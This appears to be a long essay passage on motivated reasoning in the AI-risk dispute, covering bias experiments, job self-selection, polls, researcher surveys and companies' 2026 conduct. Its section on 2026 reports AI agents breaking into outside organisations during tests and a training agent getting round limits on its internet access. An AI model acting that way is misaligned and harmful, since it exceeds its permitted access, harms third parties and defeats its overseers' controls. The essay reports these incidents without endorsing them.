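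What people want to believe may affect their judgement only by determining which question they ask. In one study that Kunda describes, people asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted things about themselves, and rated themselves as more extraverted, than people asked whether they were introverted. They didn't need to want either answer, because people tend to look for examples that fit the question. So someone who asks "how could this system escape?" and someone who asks "how could we keep it under control?" might draw different conclusions from the same knowledge.

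People also demand more evidence for bad news. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Ditto and Lopez told some people that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the first group got good news and the second got bad news. The people getting bad news watched the strip for longer before they accepted the result.

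Choosing when to stop looking can distort a person's belief even if they read every piece of evidence fairly. Suppose that articles about AI risk are equally likely to be reassuring or alarming, and that a man who hopes to be reassured reads up to five of them. If he always reads all five, he will finish with a reassuring majority half the time. If he stops as soon as he has read more reassuring articles than alarming ones, he will finish with a reassuring majority about 69% of the time. Someone who hopes to be alarmed, and stops as soon as they have read more alarming articles than reassuring ones, will finish with an alarming majority just as often.

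The saliva experiment doesn't quite prove that people's wishes influenced their judgement. Most people feel healthy and have never heard of the deficiency, so a test result indicating that they have it should surprise them, and it makes sense to spend longer checking a surprising result.

### Taking a side

A better test is to assign people to sides at random, because the two groups should then start with the same beliefs. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, did this with 98 business students, using a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Half played the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, and half the defendant. Everyone read the same 27 pages about the case and knew the other side had read them too.

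Before negotiating, the students guessed how much a real judge had awarded based on the same material. They earned a reward if they came close, and the money they won or lost in the negotiation affected their grade. The judge had awarded $30,560. On average, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants, and 35% of pairs failed to settle within half an hour, even though each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes of delay.

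Those figures come from pairs who negotiated as usual. Babcock and colleagues asked the other pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case first. Among these pairs, the gap between the guesses was only $4,676, small enough to be due to chance, and only 4% failed to settle. This fits Kunda's account well, because the students had read the facts that hurt their side but seem to have made little use of them until they were asked about weaknesses.

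In an earlier experiment, the researchers only told people about the bias, and this made no difference. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes another version of the lawsuit in which some participants learned their role before reading the material and others learned it after reading and making their guess. If the bias arises during reading, people who learn their role late should be less biased. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review the whole series and conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of the information and causes negotiations to fail.

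Being assigned a role can quickly bias people's judgement, even when they have little to gain. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) analysed a classroom exercise in which 391 law students took part in an insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. Students were randomly assigned to be lawyers for the government, lawyers for the defendant or justices, and most had their role for no more than 40 minutes. In an anonymous survey afterwards, over 50% of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with under 20% of the defendant's lawyers, and the justices were in between. In two of the six semesters, half of the students also saw a reminder to answer as neutral observers, which had no detectable effect.

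Spamann avoids calling this motivated reasoning because other research has found that the bias remains after people have given up their role and no longer have any reason to favour a side. He thinks that finding fits better with the idea that people arrange the facts into a coherent story, which they then find hard to abandon.

If that is right, money and status may matter less in the AI dispute than critics on either side think. A safety researcher spends her days imagining how systems could fail, and an engineer at an AI company spends hers getting them to work. Each could form a one-sided view of the risk even if she cared nothing for her salary or reputation.

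People who estimate dangers for a living show something similar. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article about settling lawsuits, reports that psychological experts who thought the prosecution had hired them gave criminal defendants higher risk scores than experts who had the same facts but thought the defence had hired them. Of these cases, this is the closest to a dispute among experts about how dangerous AI is.

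### Reasoning as a tool for arguing

Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?*, suggest that people reason one-sidedly because the function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments, rather than to improve one's own beliefs, as people have assumed. In a debate, an arguer can look only for points in her favour because she can rely on her opponent to find the points against her. Someone who thinks alone has no opponent, and may grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

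Jonathan Evans, who ran the belief-bias experiments described earlier, disagrees with part of this. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011), he accepts that people often construct arguments for what they already feel, and that reasoning may have evolved mainly for argument. But he argues that people later came to use the same ability for reflection and important decisions.

Mercier and Sperber's view of what reasoning evolved for is hard to test, but it suggests that people should reason better when they argue with someone who disagrees. The eight-week debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI barely narrowed the gap between them, but this is only weak evidence against the view, because no one could check the answer. Debate should help most when people can recognise a better argument once they hear it, as they can with a mathematical proof.

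### Motive or mistrust

Whenever two people react differently to the same evidence, the reason may be that they already held different beliefs, even if neither wants a particular conclusion to be true. According to Kunda, critics in the 1970s argued that existing beliefs could explain every apparent case of motivated reasoning.

In a hypothetical example, Maria and Tom both have a p(doom) of 10%, and both read a safety group's report that an AI model resisted being shut down in a test. Maria trusts the group. She thinks it would publish a report like this with 40% probability if AI will cause a catastrophe and with 10% probability if it won't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Tom thinks the group publishes alarming reports whatever it finds, and that it would have stronger evidence if the danger were real. He puts the two probabilities at 40% and 50%, which gives a ratio of 0.8.

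Maria: (1 : 9) × 4 = 4 : 9, which is about 31%.

Tom: (1 : 9) × 0.8 = 0.8 : 9, which is about 8%.

Maria and Tom started with the same estimate, read the same report and did the arithmetic correctly, but Maria's estimate is now nearly four times Tom's. If each treated a second, independent report as they had treated the first, Maria's estimate would be 64% and Tom's below 7%. An observer could easily accuse Tom of denial or Maria of wanting to be frightened.

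The observer might be right, because a motive can influence the likelihood ratios Tom assigns. He may distrust the group because it has been wrong before or because he would hate it to be right, and his answers would look the same either way.

Edwards and Smith (1996) treat it as widely accepted that people look harder for flaws in arguments that conflict with their existing beliefs. This is sensible up to a point, because a reader shown a proof that 1 equals 2 has good reason to look for the error, whatever they hope to find.

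Experiments on political reasoning often fail to separate the two explanations, according to *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020). In one common design, everyone reads about the same research method, but some learn that the results supported their side and others that the results supported their opponents. In another, everyone reads the same information, but some believe it comes from their own party and others from the opposing one.

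In an AI version of the first design, experimenters might tell half of a group of sceptics that a test had found AI models deceiving their users, and tell the other half that the same test had found no deception. The first half would probably rate the test as worse. They might be protecting a conclusion they like, or they might reason that a surprising result is more likely to come from a faulty test. The two results differ in both how welcome and how plausible they are to sceptics, so the ratings can't show which difference mattered.

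Researchers can test for motivated reasoning in a way that rules out prior beliefs as the explanation. They could choose a figure they already know, such as how often a certain model resisted shutdown, and ask a participant for the number that she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. If she says 20%, they tell her that the true figure is higher, and that a coin toss decided whether this message came from a source that is always right or one that is always wrong. By her own estimate, both sources were equally likely to say "higher", so she should still think there is a 50% chance that the message came from the reliable one. If people who dislike the idea of dangerous AI consistently trust "lower" more than "higher", their prior beliefs can't explain the difference.

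In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) surveyed 4,000 American adults and gave some of them a reason to play down climate change by letting them keep money that would otherwise go to organisations fighting it. Contrary to their prediction, they found no evidence that such motives help to explain climate change denial. A small sum of money is a weak motive compared with a career, so this doesn't show that motives never matter. But it should make people slower to assume that someone who denies a danger does so because he has a motive to.

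Another possible motive is loyalty to a group. The Cultural Cognition Project, run by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan, studies how people's group ties affect their beliefs about climate change, gun control and nuclear power. Intelligence may not protect people from motivated reasoning. Kahan writes in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that motives can influence slow, systematic thinking as well as quick reactions, and that expert scientists are sometimes prone to this too.

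Kahan has also made the stronger claim, known as motivated numeracy, that people who are good with numbers are more likely than others to misread political data in favour of their own side. Researchers still dispute this. Tappin and colleagues question the link in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2020). Skilled reasoners might instead be better at noticing when a new claim conflicts with their other beliefs, which would also drive those on opposite sides further apart. So it is unclear whether the intelligence of many people in the AI dispute is a reason to trust them more or less.

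### Motives on every side

Almost everyone who argues about AI risk has something to gain from one answer, and many have something to gain from both:

| | Reasons to want the risk to be low | Reasons to want the risk to be high |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff and investors | Income, shares, a clear conscience | Dangerous products sound powerful, and strict rules may keep out small rivals |
| AI researchers outside safety | Pride in their field | Attention and funding for their field |
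| Safety researchers and campaigners | They and their families would be safe | Their work, standing and past warnings would matter more |
| Critics who see the warnings as marketing | Being right about the hype | A stronger case against companies they distrust |
| Other readers | Relief, and no need to change their plans | Excitement, and a sense of living at a decisive time |

Opinions about AI risk are too easy to explain by motive. A critic can say that an Anthropic employee is protecting her shares if she calls the risk small, and advertising the product if she calls it large. Since motives can explain either opinion equally well, they give no reason to expect one rather than the other.

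Company staff and investors have the most money at stake, and a false belief does them little harm. The students in the lawsuit experiment missed out on a reward if their guess was far off, and they were still biased. An employee who underestimates the chance of human extinction suffers almost no extra harm from her mistake, because her private opinion hardly affects whether extinction happens, and the belief comforts her every day.

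Still, income clearly doesn't determine how likely people think an AI disaster is. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind both put the chance at 10% or more. Motivated reasoning might have more influence on employees' belief that their own work makes things better. This belief is harder to check than most claims about AI, and a worried employee who gave it up might feel obliged to resign.

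Nanda may well be right about what his work achieves, and nothing suggests that he has reasoned badly. People who left AI companies can be suspected of motivated reasoning too. Someone who gave up a well-paid job at one because of the danger, as Jeffrey Ladish did at Anthropic, would find it painful to conclude that staying would have done more good.

For AI researchers outside safety, the argument implies that they have spent their careers helping to build something terrible. Kunda's review suggests why this might bias their response. People tend to change their attitudes to justify what they have done if they chose it freely and could have foreseen bad consequences, because otherwise they would have to think of themselves as fools. The effect disappears when they can reassure themselves in some unrelated way. A career in AI closely fits the conditions of free choice and foreseeable harm.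 But the median AI researcher in the December 2024 survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, which would be surprising if researchers were mainly protecting their self-respect.

Safety researchers and campaigners have an incentive to believe the risk is large. Some have spent decades working on it, and if it turned out to be tiny, their work would lose its purpose and they would lose much of their funding and perhaps some friends. Those who have issued public warnings also have reputations to defend.

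The eight-week debate offers a little evidence on whether this stops them from changing their minds. All the concerned participants who changed their forecasts lowered them, the opposite of what we would expect if they were determined to keep their estimates of the danger high. But half of them did so because of new public attention to AI risk, and people who have been giving warnings may like to think the warnings worked.

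Critics who call warnings about AI risk marketing are themselves making a claim about motives. The claim is partly plausible, since a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extremely capable. But marketing can't explain the argument's origin, since I. J. Good worried about controlling ultraintelligent machines in 1965, when no one had one to sell. It also doesn't explain well why Jacob Coxon attacked his employers as he resigned.

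These critics have motives too. Some work on harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, and may feel that talk of extinction takes attention from their subject. They can also enjoy seeing through hype that fools other people. These motives don't count against their evidence about how companies advertise.

Other readers may have no stake beyond how the idea of AI risk makes them feel. According to Kunda, people can treat their own agitation as a sign that something may be wrong, and then look for reasons to believe that nothing is. She cites experiments in which people who had acted against their own opinions normally shifted those opinions to match what they had done, but didn't if a tranquilliser had suppressed their agitation. On this account, the listeners most frightened by a talk about AI could start looking for objections to it.

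Excitement can also make people too ready to accept arguments about AI risk. Someone who is bored by his job might like to hear that he is living through the most important years in history.

Nearly all of this is commentary. Commentators start with motives that people plausibly have and suppose that these combine with a mechanism psychologists have studied in other contexts. There is little direct evidence about AI. Karger and colleagues inferred motivated reasoning from how little people changed their forecasts and from other patterns in the tournament, all of which can be explained without it. Field's survey shows that experts who know more about safety research are more worried, but it can't show whether motives, knowledge or earlier opinions are responsible.

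A researcher could fairly easily test whether arguing for a side biases judgement about AI as quickly as it does in a legal case. They could randomly assign students to argue that AI risk is high or low, as in Spamann's classroom, and then pay them for accurate forecasts of AI test results that come out a few weeks later. This would not show how strongly a career biases judgement.

### Choosing a job to fit a belief

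People in different jobs would hold different opinions even if no job ever changed anyone's mind, because people can choose jobs that fit what they already believe. Spamann cites *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) as finding that practising lawyers' forecasts of their own cases favour the side they work for. But he points out that lawyers can often choose which side to work for, and may choose the one they already think is right.

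Choice alone can produce large gaps. Imagine 200 graduates in machine learning, of whom 100 have a p(doom) of 20% and 100 have a p(doom) of 2%. Suppose they take jobs as follows:

| | Join a team that makes AI more capable | Join a safety group | Do something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates at 20% | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Graduates at 2% | 60 | 5 | 35 |

The average p(doom) is then 6.5% on the capability teams and 18% in the safety groups. The safety researchers' average is nearly three times as high, although nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly. The gap widens further if people later leave a company because they are worried, and narrows if worried people join one hoping to make its systems safer.

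When self-selection explains a group's opinion, its members may not be biased, but their opinion is no more informative than if they were. The average among all 200 graduates is 11%, but someone who polled only the capability teams or only the safety groups would get a very different figure. Such a poll is another case of filtered evidence. Few people who find the argument for AI risk absurd become safety researchers, so the fact that most safety researchers accept it is weak evidence of how convincing it is to informed people in general.

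To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask people for their p(doom) before they start work at an AI company and again a few years later. A good comparison group would be people who narrowly missed getting the same job, because they wanted it just as much. If the new employees' estimates fell while the rejected applicants' stayed the same, that would be decent evidence that the job had changed people's minds. It still wouldn't show that they had deceived themselves, since employees may learn reassuring things that outsiders don't know.

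Both processes probably operate, and they can reinforce each other. A person who is slightly less worried than her classmates takes a job at an AI company, spends years among colleagues who feel the same, and becomes less worried still. A slightly more worried classmate who joins a safety group could become more worried in the same way.

### What exposing a motive achieves

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. For example, it would be a mistake to reject the claim that sugar rots teeth because dentists earn money from people who believe it. An argument's soundness depends on its premises and logic, which don't change when someone discovers who paid for it.

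A reader can judge for herself the claim that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power by trying to think of counterexamples, whether the claim comes from a campaigner who needs donations or an executive who wants to impress investors. She can also judge for herself the reply that language models may understand human aims because they learn from human writing.

A motive matters when the reader has to take someone's word for something. Suppose that she thinks a new AI model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and asks an evaluator who has tested it. These invented figures compare an independent evaluator with one who earns a bonus if the model is released:

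| | Says "safe" if the model is safe | Says "safe" if the model is dangerous | Likelihood ratio for "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Evaluator with a bonus | 95% | 76% | 1.25 |

If the independent evaluator says that the model is safe, the reader should become 82% confident that it is. If the evaluator with the bonus says so, the reader should become only 56% confident. An evaluator who would call the model safe whatever she found would have a ratio of 1, so her statement should leave the reader at 50%, not make the reader think that the model is dangerous. A motive can make a person's claim worthless as evidence, but the claim is evidence against itself only if the person is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true.

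People often overlook that a speaker's financial interest is a reason to give his word less weight, not evidence that his claim is false. Someone who learns that a campaigner profits from alarm may wrongly conclude that there is nothing to be alarmed about. If he also discounts AI companies' reassurances because of their financial interest, he is left with his starting estimate of the risk and whatever he can check.

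Warnings from people who have a reason to stay silent deserve more weight than their reassurances. With the figures above, the evaluator with the bonus would give a warning 24% of the time if the model is dangerous and 5% of the time if it is safe, a ratio of 4.8 in favour of danger. Her warning is therefore far stronger evidence than her reassurance, but weaker than a warning from the independent evaluator, which has a ratio of 8 (80% to 10%). Someone who speaks against her own interest can still have poor judgement or raise false alarms.

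People also disagree about which statements go against an AI company's interest. If warnings attract investors, customers or favourable rules, company heads will sometimes give them even when the danger is small, which makes a warning weaker evidence of danger. Critics who dismiss warnings as marketing therefore have a good reason to discount an executive's unsupported statement that his product could end the world, but that reason doesn't apply to an experiment that outsiders have repeated.

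A writer's motives can also affect how much weight to give an argument that readers can check. A writer with a stake in the answer may leave out the best objections, which is a reason to read his opponents too.

All this therefore matters more for some parts of the case for AI risk than for others. Readers can assess the reasoning about power and resources without trusting anybody. But to learn how a company's unreleased models behaved in private tests, or how soon its staff expect the next big advance, they mostly have to rely on people with something to gain.

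## How far does what people do match what they say about AI risk?

Much of the apparent gap between what people say about AI risk and what they do comes from comparing answers to different questions. Some of it is probably real, especially among people who say they are nearly certain of catastrophe. Most of the public says AI might destroy humanity but keeps using it, and researchers put the chance at 5% or 10% but keep building it. Many people who talk about AI risk have something to gain, so observers look at what they do, and often conclude that hardly anyone believes the warnings. AI companies are the hardest case to judge because they have an argument for building what they say they fear.

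### Agreeing, ranking and paying

People give up nothing by agreeing that AI could end humanity. If they rank that danger above their other concerns, something else has to move down the list. They give something up when they change their vote, donate money, leave a job or delay a product because of it.

A person can agree with an argument about AI risk without acting on it and still be consistent, depending on how likely and how near she thinks the danger is and whether anything she could do would reduce it. Her conduct is evidence that she doesn't believe what she says only if someone who sincerely believed it would probably act differently.

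SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, contrasts two results from a survey of 1,770 American adults that YouGov ran for Yahoo News in October 2025. In the survey, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. These answers don't conflict, because the argument for AI risk assumes that AI will be very capable. Fearing AI is also consistent with using a chatbot, since one person giving it up would barely change the danger.

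### What voters put first

Agreement was also high in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Of all respondents, 17% said it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

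The figures from these three polls range from 53% to 73%, but they don't show a rising trend, because being "somewhat concerned" about something is easier than thinking it likely. Some of the concern is also about people misusing AI rather than losing control of it. Quinnipiac found that 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents.

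Voters' priorities look very different from what people say about AI risk. A few days before the midterm elections, Saad (2026) reported for Gallup in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top concerns. When CBS News (2026) asked voters in exit polls for their single most important issue, the economy ranked first and the state of democracy second.

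AI mattered in the 2026 elections, mainly through data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities opposed building one in their community. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both made data centres central to their campaigns and won.

This is weaker evidence about priorities than it sounds, because voters could call any number of issues a "major factor", and about nine in ten said so of the cost of living and of government corruption. It is even weaker evidence of worry about extinction. Earlier in the year, CBS News found that people objected to data centres largely because of their effects on the environment and resources. Voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose data centres, but that expectation is much broader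 than a fear of extinction.

People's answers on policy fit their stated fears fairly well. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Telling a pollster that you support a law takes little effort, but a law is also the sensible thing to want if you are worried about something you can't affect on your own.

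Concern about AI risk and support for a pause match less closely in the Politico poll, in which 48% favoured a pause and 31% favoured continued development. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, at least 15% must have seen that risk and not chosen a pause. The true share is probably higher, because some people might have chosen a pause without fearing extinction. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on the poll, the option to pause described AI as already good enough, which might have appealed to people satisfied with current AI.

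The clearest sign of a real gap between words and actions would be if the 17% who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity voted on other issues, such as the price of petrol. Even then, they might expect the end to come long after their own deaths, since Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that the question was about "one day". They might also think no politician can prevent it, or have picked the most dramatic answer without much thought. A pollster could find out by asking the same people when they expect the catastrophe and which issue decided their vote.

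Some people also campaign for limits on AI. Common Dreams describes a meeting in Washington where the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, headlined a programme calling for stronger controls on AI. Sanders had proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Reliable figures on how many people give money or time to such campaigns would be better evidence than any poll, but they are hard to find.

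### Why only 3% of researchers name extinction

A similar contrast appears among researchers. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe a survey from University College London that ran in June and July 2024. They analysed answers from 4,260 people who had posted papers on AI, of whom 3,718 replied to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the replies into 51 categories and could put one reply into as many as three. These are some of the results:

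| Worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology and worry mainly about how people will use it. They use the figure for existential risk to counter the attention that long-term dangers receive.

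That seems too strong, because the result is compatible with almost every researcher taking the danger seriously. If every researcher ranked existential risk second, it would score 0%. Concern about existential risk is also spread over several categories. A fear that AI might act against human interests could count under alignment, and a fear of slowly losing human influence could count under disempowerment. The last two rows of the table, together with existential risk and alignment, add up to at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. Even the most common worry made up only about a tenth of the replies.

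AI Impacts instead asked how probable the catastrophe is, and the latest median answer was 10%. A researcher who gives that answer may also think that AI-generated misinformation is practically certain. If she takes "most worries you" to mean "is most likely to do harm", she should name misinformation.

Someone who weighs the size of each harm as well as its likelihood should usually worry most about extinction. Even a 5% chance that everyone dies amounts to about 400 million deaths on average, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. So people who give extinction that chance but worry more about misinformation either don't rank their worries this way or don't fully believe their own probability.

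Some evidence suggests that experts don't rank their worries purely by severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts each chose the three areas of risk, out of 24, that concerned them most over the next five years. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% of them would have picked each area. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% picked. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%, although IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* lists it among the areas that experts rated most severe. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among their concerns but twentieth in severity.

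The teams behind the two surveys of researchers criticise each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that AI Impacts treats its respondents as if they had special access to the future, and that its focus on existential risk affects how it frames its questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median of 5% as everyone else in 2023, so worried enthusiasts can't have produced that figure. It adds that O'Donovan and colleagues left out a fifth of their completed surveys and did not report trying to measure whether some kinds of people were less likely to reply. Both teams are defending their own work, but O'Donovan and colleagues' response rate of 7.6% does need correcting, because it counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people they analysed were 4.3% of the 99,516 they had invited.

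Better sampling wouldn't remove the difference between the headline figures, because one survey measured priority and the other probability.

Another pair of results is harder to reconcile. Of the London respondents, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In AI Impacts' later survey, 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad. If both samples represented the same population, at least 38% of researchers would hold both opinions. Someone could consistently hold both if she took the London question to be about AI's everyday effects, or if she expects enormous benefits, though most people would not accept a one in ten chance of dying to get something they wanted.

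*four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes AI researchers' public tone as "wildly out of step" with survey results in which half of them give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. A commenter objected that this treats the reported numbers as all-things-considered judgements. A researcher may arrive at 10% from the arguments she knows but give those arguments little weight when she decides what to do, because she distrusts this kind of reasoning. Her conduct would then match what she really believes, which differs from the number she gave in the survey.

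Researchers' views on policy show another partial mismatch. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 64% thought it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but just under 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI. So at least roughly a quarter found the danger plausible but didn't ask for a slowdown. The sample is small, so this is weak evidence, and some of those researchers may think that slowing down would be impossible or would make things worse.

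### What interest rates and bets reveal

Investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money if their opinions are wrong. Some economists have therefore looked for investors' beliefs about AI in real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation.

People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. People who expect to be much richer soon also have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. In both cases lenders demand more interest and borrowers are willing to pay it, so a widespread belief in either AI doom or an AI boom should raise rates. A standard approximation is:

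r ≈ δ + h + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, δ is people's ordinary impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. For simplicity, we can set δ to 0 and γ to 1. A γ of 1 means that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.

| What investors expect | h | g | Real rate |
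|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction, ordinary growth | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% chance of extinction by 2100, ordinary growth | 0.07% | 2% | 2.07% |
| 10% chance of extinction within ten years, ordinary growth | 1.05% | 2% | 3.05% |
| No extinction, very rapid growth | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Interest rates are a poor test of whether investors share the typical researcher's p(doom). A 5% risk spread over this century would raise rates by less than a tenth of a percentage point, too little to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy. Even a 10% risk within a decade would raise them by only about one percentage point. Low rates are much stronger evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth than that they think the risk of doom is low.

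Investors might expect such advanced AI within the life of a 30-year bond if they agreed with AI researchers about timing. Portfolio reports that the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But when asked about automating every occupation, the researchers put the date at 2098, so their answers don't give investors a clear forecast to trade on.

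The usual objection to inferring beliefs about AI risk from markets is that an investor who correctly bets on human extinction can't collect or spend her winnings. Supporters of the interest rate argument can reply that she doesn't need the catastrophe to happen. If she bets now that rates will rise, she makes money as soon as other investors become worried.

Her bet pays off only if other investors become worried in time. If most of them stay calm until the end, or she runs out of money first, she loses even though she was right. A small group of well-informed people also can't move the world's bond markets much. So low interest rates show what people with a lot of money expect, and are weak evidence about whether AI researchers or campaigners mean what they say.

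In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 up front in a bet on whether AI would end the world. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if it hasn't by 1 January 2030. If Yudkowsky had no other way to borrow, and would normally be willing to pay 2% a year above inflation, the deal would make sense for him only if he put the chance of catastrophe by then above about 35%.

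In practice, the bet is a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. A bank loan at a lower rate would suit both pessimists and optimists better, since nobody would repay that after extinction either. The bet puts Yudkowsky's reputation behind his prediction, but $100 is a small sacrifice.

Sceptics also ask worried people whether they save for retirement. The psychologist Paul Bloom describes a computer science professor who put the chance of extinction within about ten years at 99% and avoided this question. A pension is hard to justify for someone that certain. But a person who puts the chance at 10% has, by her own estimate, a 90% chance of needing the money, so she should save almost as much as her neighbours. Even at 50%, a pension could make sense, because the money only has to be useful if she survives.

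### What the companies did in 2026

Companies that build AI can affect the danger directly, so their conduct is better evidence of their beliefs than a voter's is. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

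Over the following months both OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work:

| Company and month | What it paused | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models, for two weeks | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July |
| Anthropic, August | Some higher-risk training and external tests of hacking ability, for several weeks | Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
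| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, with training to restart only once it was confident in new safeguards | An agent in training had got round the limits on its internet access |

These pauses are actions, and they delayed the companies in a race where both think time is valuable. Each pause followed an incident rather than a new argument. The heads of both companies had signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, so they had publicly accepted the argument three years before their models attacked anyone.

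The argument about instrumental convergence probably affected how the companies interpreted the incidents. An executive who had never heard of it might have treated the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary security failure, fixed the test environment and carried on training. But the companies also had more familiar reasons to pause, including lawsuits, regulators and embarrassment. A software company with no view on existential risk might also halt a product that had started breaking into other firms' systems. The pauses are therefore only moderate evidence that the companies act on a belief in existential risk.

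They were also small compared with the risk that some of their staff describe. IDM notes that many risk-management frameworks class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, which would normally make countermeasures mandatory. Evan Hubinger puts the chance that everyone dies within a decade at more than 10%, which is roughly half as likely per year but a far worse outcome. No regulator would accept a pause of a few weeks as an adequate response to that level of risk from an airline or a nuclear plant.

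Insider.gr reports that the Hugging Face attack became public in late July and that other developers disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards. It says Coxon resigned in September and that, in the same week, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told staff he was open to slowing down. That Saturday Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development and for independent outsiders to evaluate models. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators whatever its rivals did, but the slowdown depended on others joining in.

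*Politico*, a Russian article in Kommersant, reports that Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of questions about safety. If safety was the main reason, this is one of the more expensive decisions any company has made over AI risk, but companies postpone share sales for many reasons. Kommersant adds that an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to slow down together could break American antitrust law, because it might look like collusion. This is a real obstacle, though it also gives a company that would prefer not to slow down a convenient excuse.

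Individual employees can make sacrifices without waiting for their company to do so. Coxon reportedly left before his equity had vested, which probably cost him a good deal of money. His resignation is strong evidence that he believed what he said. We can infer little from it about his former colleagues, because for almost any issue, a company of thousands will usually include a few people willing to resign over it.

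He wrote that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private, according to International Business Times Australia. If he is right, some company leaders believe AI is more dangerous than they admit, and their conduct is even further from their beliefs than from their public statements. This is one man's account, and he had just fallen out with his employer. But Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, also expressed alarm that week, saying he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Semafor).

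### The case for staying at the frontier

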